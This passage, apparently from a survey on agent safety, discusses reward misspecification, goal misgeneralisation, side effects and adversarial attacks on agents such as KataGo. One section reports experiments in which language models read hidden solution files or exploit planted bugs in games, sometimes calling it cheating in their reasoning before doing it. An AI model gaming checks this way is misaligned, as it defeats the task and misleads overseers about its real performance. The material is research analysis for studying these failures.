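Despite these problems, language-model agents now complete much longer tasks than they did a few years ago. METR measures this with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

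METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about 270 times GPT-4's. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can't show how far the newest models have advanced. This increase is compatible with the findings on incoherence, because a model can make far fewer errors while a larger share of them are inconsistent.

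A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and the horizon is much shorter at 80%. If an agent failed at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured gap is wider. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. One likely reason for the wider gap is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model fails at some short ones while completing some long ones.

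The 80% horizon is also growing quickly, doubling every 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). But requiring more than 80% reliability shortens the horizon much further. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes.

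## Wrong objectives: reward hacking, side effects and misgeneralised goals

An agent's success rate measures how often it earns its reward, but an agent can earn its reward without doing what people want. A delivery robot could mark parcels as delivered without delivering them, which is reward hacking. It could deliver every parcel but leave fire doors wedged open, which is a side effect. Or it could go to the reception desk whatever the address, because every customer in training was waiting there, which is goal misgeneralisation. In each case the robot may be very good at finding its way and opening doors, so more training on the same reward in the same buildings may not help.

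### A reward that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world in which people care about L attributes but the reward depends on only J of them. More of any attribute makes people better off but uses limited resources, so the agent can't keep raising every attribute forever.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so the sum of squares is already at its limit.

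| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while the true value peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting level. Designers who stopped checking halfway would conclude that the reward worked well.

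Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in one state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If such an attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. They also prove that optimising any incomplete reward eventually leaves people worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount, if two conditions hold. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every optimisation algorithm.

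The losses can become so large because each further unit traded gains less and loses more. Suppose two attributes share a fixed budget, so raising the first by one unit lowers the second by one unit, and an attribute at level s is worth 1 − e^(−s). Both start at 0. Raising the first to 5 gains 0.99, but lowering the second to −5 loses 147. If every unit were always worth the same, the trade would cause no net loss however far it went, and the theorem would not apply.

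In this model, better optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, among others, for a related warning that agents with an imperfect objective may fail suddenly as they become more capable.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the best possible true value with L attributes is 10√L, and an agent that fully optimises a reward that includes J of them reaches a true value of 10√J. These formulas are calculated from the example, as the paper doesn't examine what happens as the number of attributes grows.

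| Attributes people care about | Best possible value | Result if the reward names two | Result if the reward names half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 14.1 (71%) | 14.1 (71%) |
| 16 | 40 | 14.1 (35%) | 28.3 (71%) |
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 (14%) | 70.7 (71%) |

So the proportional loss depends on the share of attributes that the reward omits, not on the size of the environment. Adding forty empty side rooms to the robot's corridor adds states but nothing that people value, while a city adds pedestrians, cyclists, noise and other people's property, each of which the designer has to think of. The model is pessimistic because it assumes that everything competes for the same resources. A robot can sometimes deliver faster by taking a better route that disturbs nobody.

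### Rewards for intermediate steps

A reward can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that is nearly right but gives a little credit for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its example, the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If it stays at the instrumental goal instead, it gets an average of M/20 per step. This is more than it would average by pursuing the real goal, so the best policy under this reward never pursues it.

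The longer the horizon, the smaller the error needed to cause this. If the real goal gives a reward of M once every T steps, any intermediate reward above M/T per step makes it better to keep collecting that reward than to pursue the goal. This threshold is 5% of M when T = 20, but only about 0.03% when T = 3,000, the number of steps in the five-minute delivery. A robot given a small bonus for standing in the lift could therefore keep riding it instead of making the delivery.

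This is awkward because long tasks are also where designers most want to reward progress, to help the agent explore. Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged avoids the problem, for example by subtracting the bonus when the robot leaves the lift. But the shaping has to take that exact form, and a reward learned from people's judgements may not.

### Loopholes and the difficulty of honest success

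*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot whose objective is to reduce visible clutter, which could put things in the wrong cupboards or under tables. A larger house has more places to hide things. More generally, if each part of an environment independently has a 1% chance of containing a loophole, the chance of at least one loophole is about 10% with 10 parts, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500.

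Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, and they argue that powerful pretrained models can make such failures worse. However, a collection of striking cases can't show how common these failures are, or whether they become more common in harder environments.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty by planting loopholes in text games, so that a program could detect when a model used one. Each game came with a simulated file system containing the solution and the game's source code, which had a bug. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug filled out short guesses with the correct letters. In Tower of Hanoi, it let the player put a large disk on a smaller one.

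Five language models played three games at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level.

| Game | What changes | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves that scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

For most combinations of model and game, the hack rate (the share of runs in which the model used a loophole) rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate comes from only ten runs, so the individual curves are noisy. If a model hacks half the time, the standard error of its measured rate is about 16 percentage points. But noise alone would be unlikely to produce an increase in most of the combinations.

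The likely explanation is that cheating gains little when a model can win honestly. All three changes make honest success less likely, but they do not all make the game longer. Adding disks does, since the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 127, while allowing fewer guesses in Wordle makes the game shorter and leaves the set of possible words unchanged. This suggests that the size of the environment is not what matters most.

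These experiments tested finished models, so they don't show what training on hard tasks would do. But group-relative training could have a similar effect. If a task is too hard to solve honestly and one of 16 attempts passes by cheating, training reinforces only the hack, with the same advantage of 3.9 that a lone honest success would get. On an easier task where eight honest attempts also pass, the hack and each honest success get an advantage of 0.88.

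A complex environment can also make a loophole harder to find. In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues put the solution file in six progressively less accessible places, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, always hacked when the prompt gave the location and never did otherwise. More capable models could weaken this protection, because they are better at searching.

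Longer interactions give a model more time to search. Three of the models played series of ten Wordle games while remembering the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they nearly always used it again. In a separate test, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the hack rate of all five models, but not to zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.

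Roth and colleagues also tested twelve models on a larger set of games. The average hack rate was 17%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models that won more often without hacking were not clearly more likely to hack. The correlation between the two rates, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.3, and it falls to about 0.1 without the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5-Codex won without hacking about as often as GPT-5.4 but had a hack rate of 23%. Differences in how developers train their models probably affect the hack rate more than general ability does.

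Some of the recorded hacks may not have been attempts to cheat, because opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model was only exploring the files. But in several of the published reasoning records, models describe a bug as an exploit or a cheat and then decide to use it.

### Side effects

A robot loses no reward for wedging a fire door if its reward function doesn't include fire doors. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, side effects are changes to the omitted attributes, and the simplest remedy is to forbid them. In the recommender example, this means keeping diversity and well-being at 7. But the rest of the budget is already divided optimally between revenue and engagement, so the agent can't improve anything. The true value stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

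Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true value per unit of resources spent on it,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the true value, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. In the example this equals 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes improves the true value at first, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources. People then have to change the reward before the agent goes too far. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

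Combining the two remedies works best. At each stage the reward names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent has to leave the others alone:

1. The reward names revenue (1) and diversity (7). The agent moves both to 5, and the true value rises from 16 to 18.
2. The reward names engagement (1) and well-being (7). The agent moves both to 5, and the true value reaches its maximum of 20.

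Under some assumptions about the shapes of U and C, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best possible state. However, the procedure requires people to know how much they care about every attribute, and the agent to avoid affecting attributes outside the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown, as it probably is in a city.

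Attainable utility preservation is a penalty that doesn't require a list of what people value. It penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, even arbitrary ones:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could still achieve on the i-th of n auxiliary goals after taking action a, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The idea is that an action that destroys something usually also removes the agent's ability to achieve some other goal.

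Suppose a crate blocks the robot's way. The robot can push it into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or to the side, which takes slightly longer. One auxiliary goal is to have the crate in its original place, and the other is to reach the charger. With λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Action | Reward | Value for the crate goal | Value for the charger goal | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
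| Do nothing | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Push into the corner | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Push to the side | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.875 |

The robot pushes the crate to the side, although nobody specified that crates matter. If λ were 40, the penalty for even this action would be 1, and the robot would do nothing.

The penalty depends on accurate value estimates, which are harder to learn when horizons are long. If each estimate had an independent random error of 0.1, the estimated difference for an action that changes nothing would still average about 0.11, more than twice the real change from pushing the crate to the side. Doing nothing would never incur this false penalty, so noisy estimates would bias the robot towards inaction.

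Other people and random events also change the environment, which makes it harder to choose a baseline for measuring the robot's effects. If the penalty measures changes since the morning, the robot loses reward for every chair that somebody else has moved. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but requires predicting what everyone else would have done. Side effects are therefore likely to be harder to control in environments with more people, more things they value or longer horizons, even when the task itself stays easy.

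### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly what its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on versions of Procgen games in which something else always or usually coincided with the reward. They then changed the games so that the two no longer coincided.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
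|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right end | The coin is anywhere | Generally ran past the coin to the right end |
| Maze | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | The target is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

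In the Keys and Chests environment, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required one key. Collecting every key was a good strategy when chests were plentiful, but it wasted time when keys were plentiful.

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels that varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. They generalised well by the usual measure, because they could still avoid obstacles in new levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, placed the coin at random in 50,000 new levels and found that a standard agent reached it in 59.1% of them. A simple program that always moved or jumped to the right reached it in 55.5%, so the agent's score mostly measures how often the coin happened to be in the path of an agent running right.

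It is also hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But its value network gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence barely changed those values. The agent's policy and value network had thus learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

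Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, and some other goal must correlate with the reward in training but not in testing. Complex environments make both conditions more likely, because they usually require varied training and contain many things that accompany success and are easier to recognise or more frequent than the reward itself. But the conditions don't guarantee that an agent will learn the wrong goal, which also depends on what is easiest for the network and algorithm to learn.

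A competent agent with a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

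### How often the coin has to move

An agent that learns the wrong goal in one environment might learn the right one in a more varied environment. When Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agents pursued the coin much more often in the test. Randomising the coin's position in a larger share of levels helped more.

This correction is surprisingly small. An agent that runs right and misses 41% of randomly placed coins, as the standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues did, loses only about 0.8% of its total reward when 2% of levels have such coins. But 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels. At the same rate, a robot trained in 200 buildings would find the customer away from reception in only four.

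Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs for each setting. They moved the coin a short way in many levels instead of a long way in a few. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agents learned to find it anywhere in the level. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so in about two thirds of the training levels it was not at the very end.

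When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese in Maze appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner, the agents still relied on its location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent can go to the corner first and then look for the cheese nearby. This policy earns nearly full reward when the region is small, so training does little to change it.

Longer training episodes can also correct a wrong goal. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that always preferred shields did well. When it later played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples. Agents trained on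 episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The agents differed only in the length of their training episodes, so this is direct evidence that a longer horizon can make a learned goal more reliable.

However, an agent may do lasting damage before it receives the correction. Shah and colleagues put a learning agent in a small forest and rewarded it for every tree it chopped. New trees grew more slowly when few were left, so the best policy was to leave some standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always raised its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

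### What more variety can miss

More levels expose a false goal only if the level generator sometimes separates it from the true one. Suppose customers are away from reception in one building in a thousand. A set of 200 random buildings then has an 82% chance of containing no such building, while a set of 10,000 has a 0.005% chance. If the generator always puts customers at reception, varying the floor plans, lighting and door handles makes the robot better at reaching reception but not at finding customers elsewhere.

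The mistake must also reduce the reward in training often enough to affect learning. A robot that goes to reception first and finds the customer a moment later loses very little reward, as in the mazes where the cheese is confined to a small region. Designers can correct for rare cases by including them more often in training, but only if they know which cases matter. Shah and colleagues call this the core difficulty, because some conditions stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which might learn to book restaurants rather than whatever kind of meeting its user prefers.

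They found a simple case in Gopher, a large language model that learned a task from examples in its prompt, without any reinforcement learning. The model had to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 and ask the user for the values of the unknown letters. The letters and numbers varied across the ten examples, but every example had exactly two unknowns, so the model always needed to ask something. It asked sensible questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none it often asked a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was.

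Shah and colleagues point out that researchers deliberately designed many of the known examples to produce this failure. The examples therefore show that it can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. A better test would vary, one at a time, the features that stayed fixed in training and count how many reveal a wrong goal.

Designers could let the agent look for ambiguous cases and ask about them, instead of trying to foresee every difference themselves. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with their company's proprietary algorithm. It compared the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, and produced two possible goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person chose between them by looking at one picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent reached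 the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. Without the person's answer, an agent that pursued both goals reached it in 65.4%.

The method needed some experience of the changed levels, so it could not have detected the problem in advance. A single answer was enough because there were only two candidate goals. In principle, ten yes-or-no answers could pick out one goal from about a thousand, but only if the algorithm had included the right goal among the candidates and people could tell them apart.

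## Robustness to adversaries and shifted conditions

An agent with the right goal can still fail in conditions that are too rare to affect its average return. In the earlier robot example, the robot earns 6 for any slow delivery and 10 for a fast one on a dry floor, but loses 20 for a fast one on a wet floor. If the share of wet floors is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%, going fast earns 7 on average and is the better policy. But when 20% of floors are wet, going fast earns only 4 on average, so a designer who wants the best guaranteed result should make the robot go slowly.

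### The worst case as an objective

A robust MDP turns the wish for the best guaranteed result into an objective. Instead of a single rule for the next state, it has a set U of possible transition models, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them:

max_π min_{P∈U} E_P[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The problem is tractable if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, meaning that the worst model for one state and action places no restriction on the others. The Bellman equation then only needs an extra minimum:

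V(s) = max_a min_{p∈U(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

For each state and action separately, an algorithm can shift as much probability as U allows towards the next states with the lowest values. It repeats this until the values converge.

However, assuming independence can make the model far too pessimistic. Suppose the robot's route has ten corridors, a cleaner mops one of them at a time, and the robot has a 20% chance of slipping in a wet corridor. Its actual chance of finishing without slipping is 80%. A model with independent uncertainty allows all ten corridors to be wet at once, so its worst-case chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

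Linking the corridors removes this pessimism but can make the problem intractable. Suppose a building has n doors, and each door blocks one of two corridors depending on which way it swings. The robot gets a random delivery from a fixed list. Every delivery passes through three corridors and fails if a door blocks any of them. If each corridor could be blocked independently, the worst case would be that all of them are blocked. With the doors, there are 2ⁿ possible arrangements, and deciding whether any of them makes every delivery fail is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. So even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, let alone finding the best one.

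Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that worst-case methods of this kind are practical only in simple environments where the disturbance has few dimensions. They used reinforcement learning to search for bad cases instead.

### Opponents that win by falling over

If the agent under attack, the victim, has a fixed policy, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The two-player game then becomes an ordinary MDP, which the attacker can try to solve with a standard algorithm. The victim's worst case is at least as bad as its results against this attacker, but a failed attack is little evidence of robustness because a better attacker might have won.

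Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to attack simulated robots in three kinds of game: football penalties, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. The robots under attack had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves or each other. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps.

The adversarial blocker beat the runner in 86% of games. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner.

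| Runner | Loses to a normal blocker | Loses to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by blocking it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough in the running and wrestling games, where opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, though they won 30% to 50% of some penalty shootouts.

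Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary won by tripping the runner, which is a more ordinary way to win, so the extra training may have removed the runner's original confusion.

### Whether larger environments are easier to attack

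Gleave and colleagues suspected that an agent is easier to attack if the adversary controls more of its observations. In sumo, when the wrestlers have four-legged "ant" bodies, the adversary's joints account for 15 of the victim's inputs. When they have humanoid bodies, the number is 24. The adversary won much less often in the ant version than in the humanoid version.

Two bodies are weak evidence for a trend, and these two differ in more than the number of joints. A wrestler loses by falling over, and a four-legged body is presumably less likely to fall. Even among the humanoids, the adversary did better than ordinary opponents against only one of the three victims.

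Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of failure with only about a dozen inputs. Their simulated robot moves two boxes to a cart while a person walks about on the far side of a road that neither can cross. The robot sees every position exactly, and the person is irrelevant to the task. All five trained robots performed almost perfectly when the person moved at random, but an adversarial person could make some of them freeze by loitering near a corner. The average return fell by up to 126%, since a frozen robot keeps accumulating small penalties for time.

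During training, the person moved randomly and covered only part of the area. When Lim and Soh trained robots with a person who walked in longer straight lines and so covered more of it, the adversaries had almost no effect. It is unclear from the paper whether these adversaries had trained against the new robots, which would be the harder test. Still, the result suggests that the coverage of the training data matters more than the number of inputs, although more inputs make good coverage harder to achieve.

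The number of states does not reliably predict difficulty either. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained agents on small poker games while an adversary removed some of their legal actions. The table compares the agents' average reward per hand when the adversary chose the removals and when they were random. With no actions removed, the agents scored between −0.09 and −0.18.

| States in which the agent acts | Random removal | Targeted removal |
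|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur emphasises that the ratio of harm from targeted removal to harm from random removal grows from 2.2 to 4.8 with the size of the game. But nearly all of that growth comes with the first increase in size, mostly because random removal then does less harm. In two games on a grid, the ratio was 1.9 with 149 states and only 1.4 with 18,604. Kujur attributes the lower ratio to many states in the larger grid game mattering about equally, so the adversary gains little by targeting particular ones.

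The poker results suggest that testing agents with random faults can be misleading. Such a test would have looked more reassuring in the larger games, although the worst case there was no better.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated wrestlers may have been vulnerable only because they were not especially good at wrestling. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a strong player is also vulnerable, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and can capture groups by surrounding them. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and uses its network to guide a search before each move.

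The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker, earlier versions. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not access its weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

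| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million helps somewhat but takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single Elo rating for each player cannot represent this cycle, which limits any study that measures skill by ratings alone.

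The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. People were much more successful with the adversary's method. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

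### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of self-play games, well under 1%, from positions containing such rings.
2. The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. Each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker.
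3. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three versions nearly always beat the original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each of them.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Positions the defender searches per move |
|---|---|---|---|
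| Practice positions (December 2023) | KataGo gives away two stones for no reason | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | A ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

Four of the five attacks are variations on the ring, and a human player can handle all of them in much the same way. The defended networks seem to have learned the variations they saw in training without learning the general principle.

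The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but this would require a way to find attacks with less compute.

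Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined both types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They had their programs play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. This is a large improvement, but the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also done well against the original adversary.

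Another possible remedy is to start self-play from positions in the middle of a game. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes several such methods, mainly as ways to save compute. KataGo already used one of them before the attack, so that method is evidently not enough by itself. It seems to be an open question whether any Go program of 2026 could withstand a newly trained adversary.

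### Why average skill hides the weakness

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A billion games of 250 moves would contain at most 2.5 × 10¹¹ of them, so a program has to generalise to almost every position it encounters. KataGo usually does this extremely well, but it has trouble with kinds of position that hardly ever arise in self-play.

Suppose such positions come up in a fraction q of games, and the program loses a fraction f of those games that it would otherwise have won. Its win rate falls by about qf. If q is one in a million and f is 1, the program loses one extra game in a million, which no ordinary tournament would detect. Training also does little to correct the mistake, because almost all the data come from other positions. But an opponent who can steer nearly every game into these positions raises q almost to 1, and the program then loses nearly every game.

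Another problem with self-play is that both players share the same blind spot. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the opposing copy won't try to capture it, so the ring survives and the game's result appears to confirm the rating. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, partly because an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

Self-play probably isn't the whole cause. Ju and colleagues tested networks that had learned from a million human games instead of self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games against the adversary. These networks were much smaller than KataGo's, and the test began with the ring already in place. But large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a lack of examples could explain both results.

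Other games provide similar evidence. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that AlphaZero-style agents can become champions without becoming experts, particularly in games where perfect play depends on a pattern across the whole position. An agent only has to beat the opponents it meets to become a champion.

Training against a varied population of opponents could expose more blind spots. So could algorithms designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such algorithms have worked well in poker and the board game Stratego, and Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both recommend them for future work.

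### Changed conditions without an opponent

Conditions can also move outside the training range without an adversary. Suppose the delivery robot trained at two metres a second on floors with a friction coefficient μ between 0.4 and 0.6, and learned to brake 60 cm before an obstacle. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
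|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (in the training range) | 41 cm | Stops in time |
| 0.4 (edge of the range) | 51 cm | Stops in time |
| 0.35 | 58 cm | Stops in time |
| 0.3 | 68 cm | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.2 | 102 cm | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.1 | 204 cm | 1.7 m/s |

The robot hits nothing at friction levels within the training range or slightly outside it. When friction falls below about 0.34, it hits every obstacle, although friction has changed no more than it did in training. A perfect training score doesn't show how close this threshold is. Domain randomisation with friction as low as 0.1 would prevent the collisions, but unless the robot could sense the floor's grip, it would have to start braking two metres early everywhere.

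Some measurements of another kind of change, the loss of actions, come from Kujur's smaller grid game, in which the agent has to reach a goal while a predator tries to intercept it.

| Change | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Never able to move up | 0.71 |
| Each action unavailable 30% of the time, at random | 0.04 |
| An adversary chooses which action to remove in each state | −0.58 |

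The agent kept training under each change, so these figures include the effects of any adaptation. It could plan around a permanent fault without losing reward, but unpredictable faults removed nearly all of its reward even without an adversary. The size of a change to the environment is therefore a poor measure of how much reward an agent will lose.

### How much this matters in practice

One objection to the Go results is that the attacker had unusual advantages. It could query KataGo's network without limit, the network never changed, and training the ring adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A company with a private system could limit queries, look for suspicious ones and keep updating the policy.

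These measures would help, but an attacker needs this much access only to discover a weakness, not to use it. The Go expert learned the attack from game records. Many products also contain publicly available models, which an attacker can study in private. Some attacks also need less compute. The one in which KataGo gives away stones took about 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

A stronger objection is that few real environments contain an opponent who searches for mistakes. The evidence partly supports this objection. Random and motionless opponents hardly ever beat the simulated runner or wrestlers, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously used KataGo's weaknesses, although many players had practised with it since 2019. For a robot in a closed warehouse, good average performance and some tests in plausible bad conditions may be enough.

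Other people can make money from the mistakes of agents that trade shares or detect fraud. Rare failures add up even without an opponent. If one delivery in a million goes badly wrong, a fleet that makes ten million deliveries a day will have ten accidents a day.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other respects, though, these programs should be easier to defend than agents in most environments. Unlike a delivery robot in a city, they play under rules that never change, face opponents with at most a few hundred legal moves, and are far better at their task than any human.

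## Safety limits and the cost of verifying them

An engineer who wants to deploy a delivery robot among people needs a way to specify how much danger is acceptable and evidence that the robot stays within that limit.

### Rewards with a limit on cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function to the reward. The agent maximises its expected return J_r while keeping its expected total cost J_c at or below a limit d:

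max_π J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

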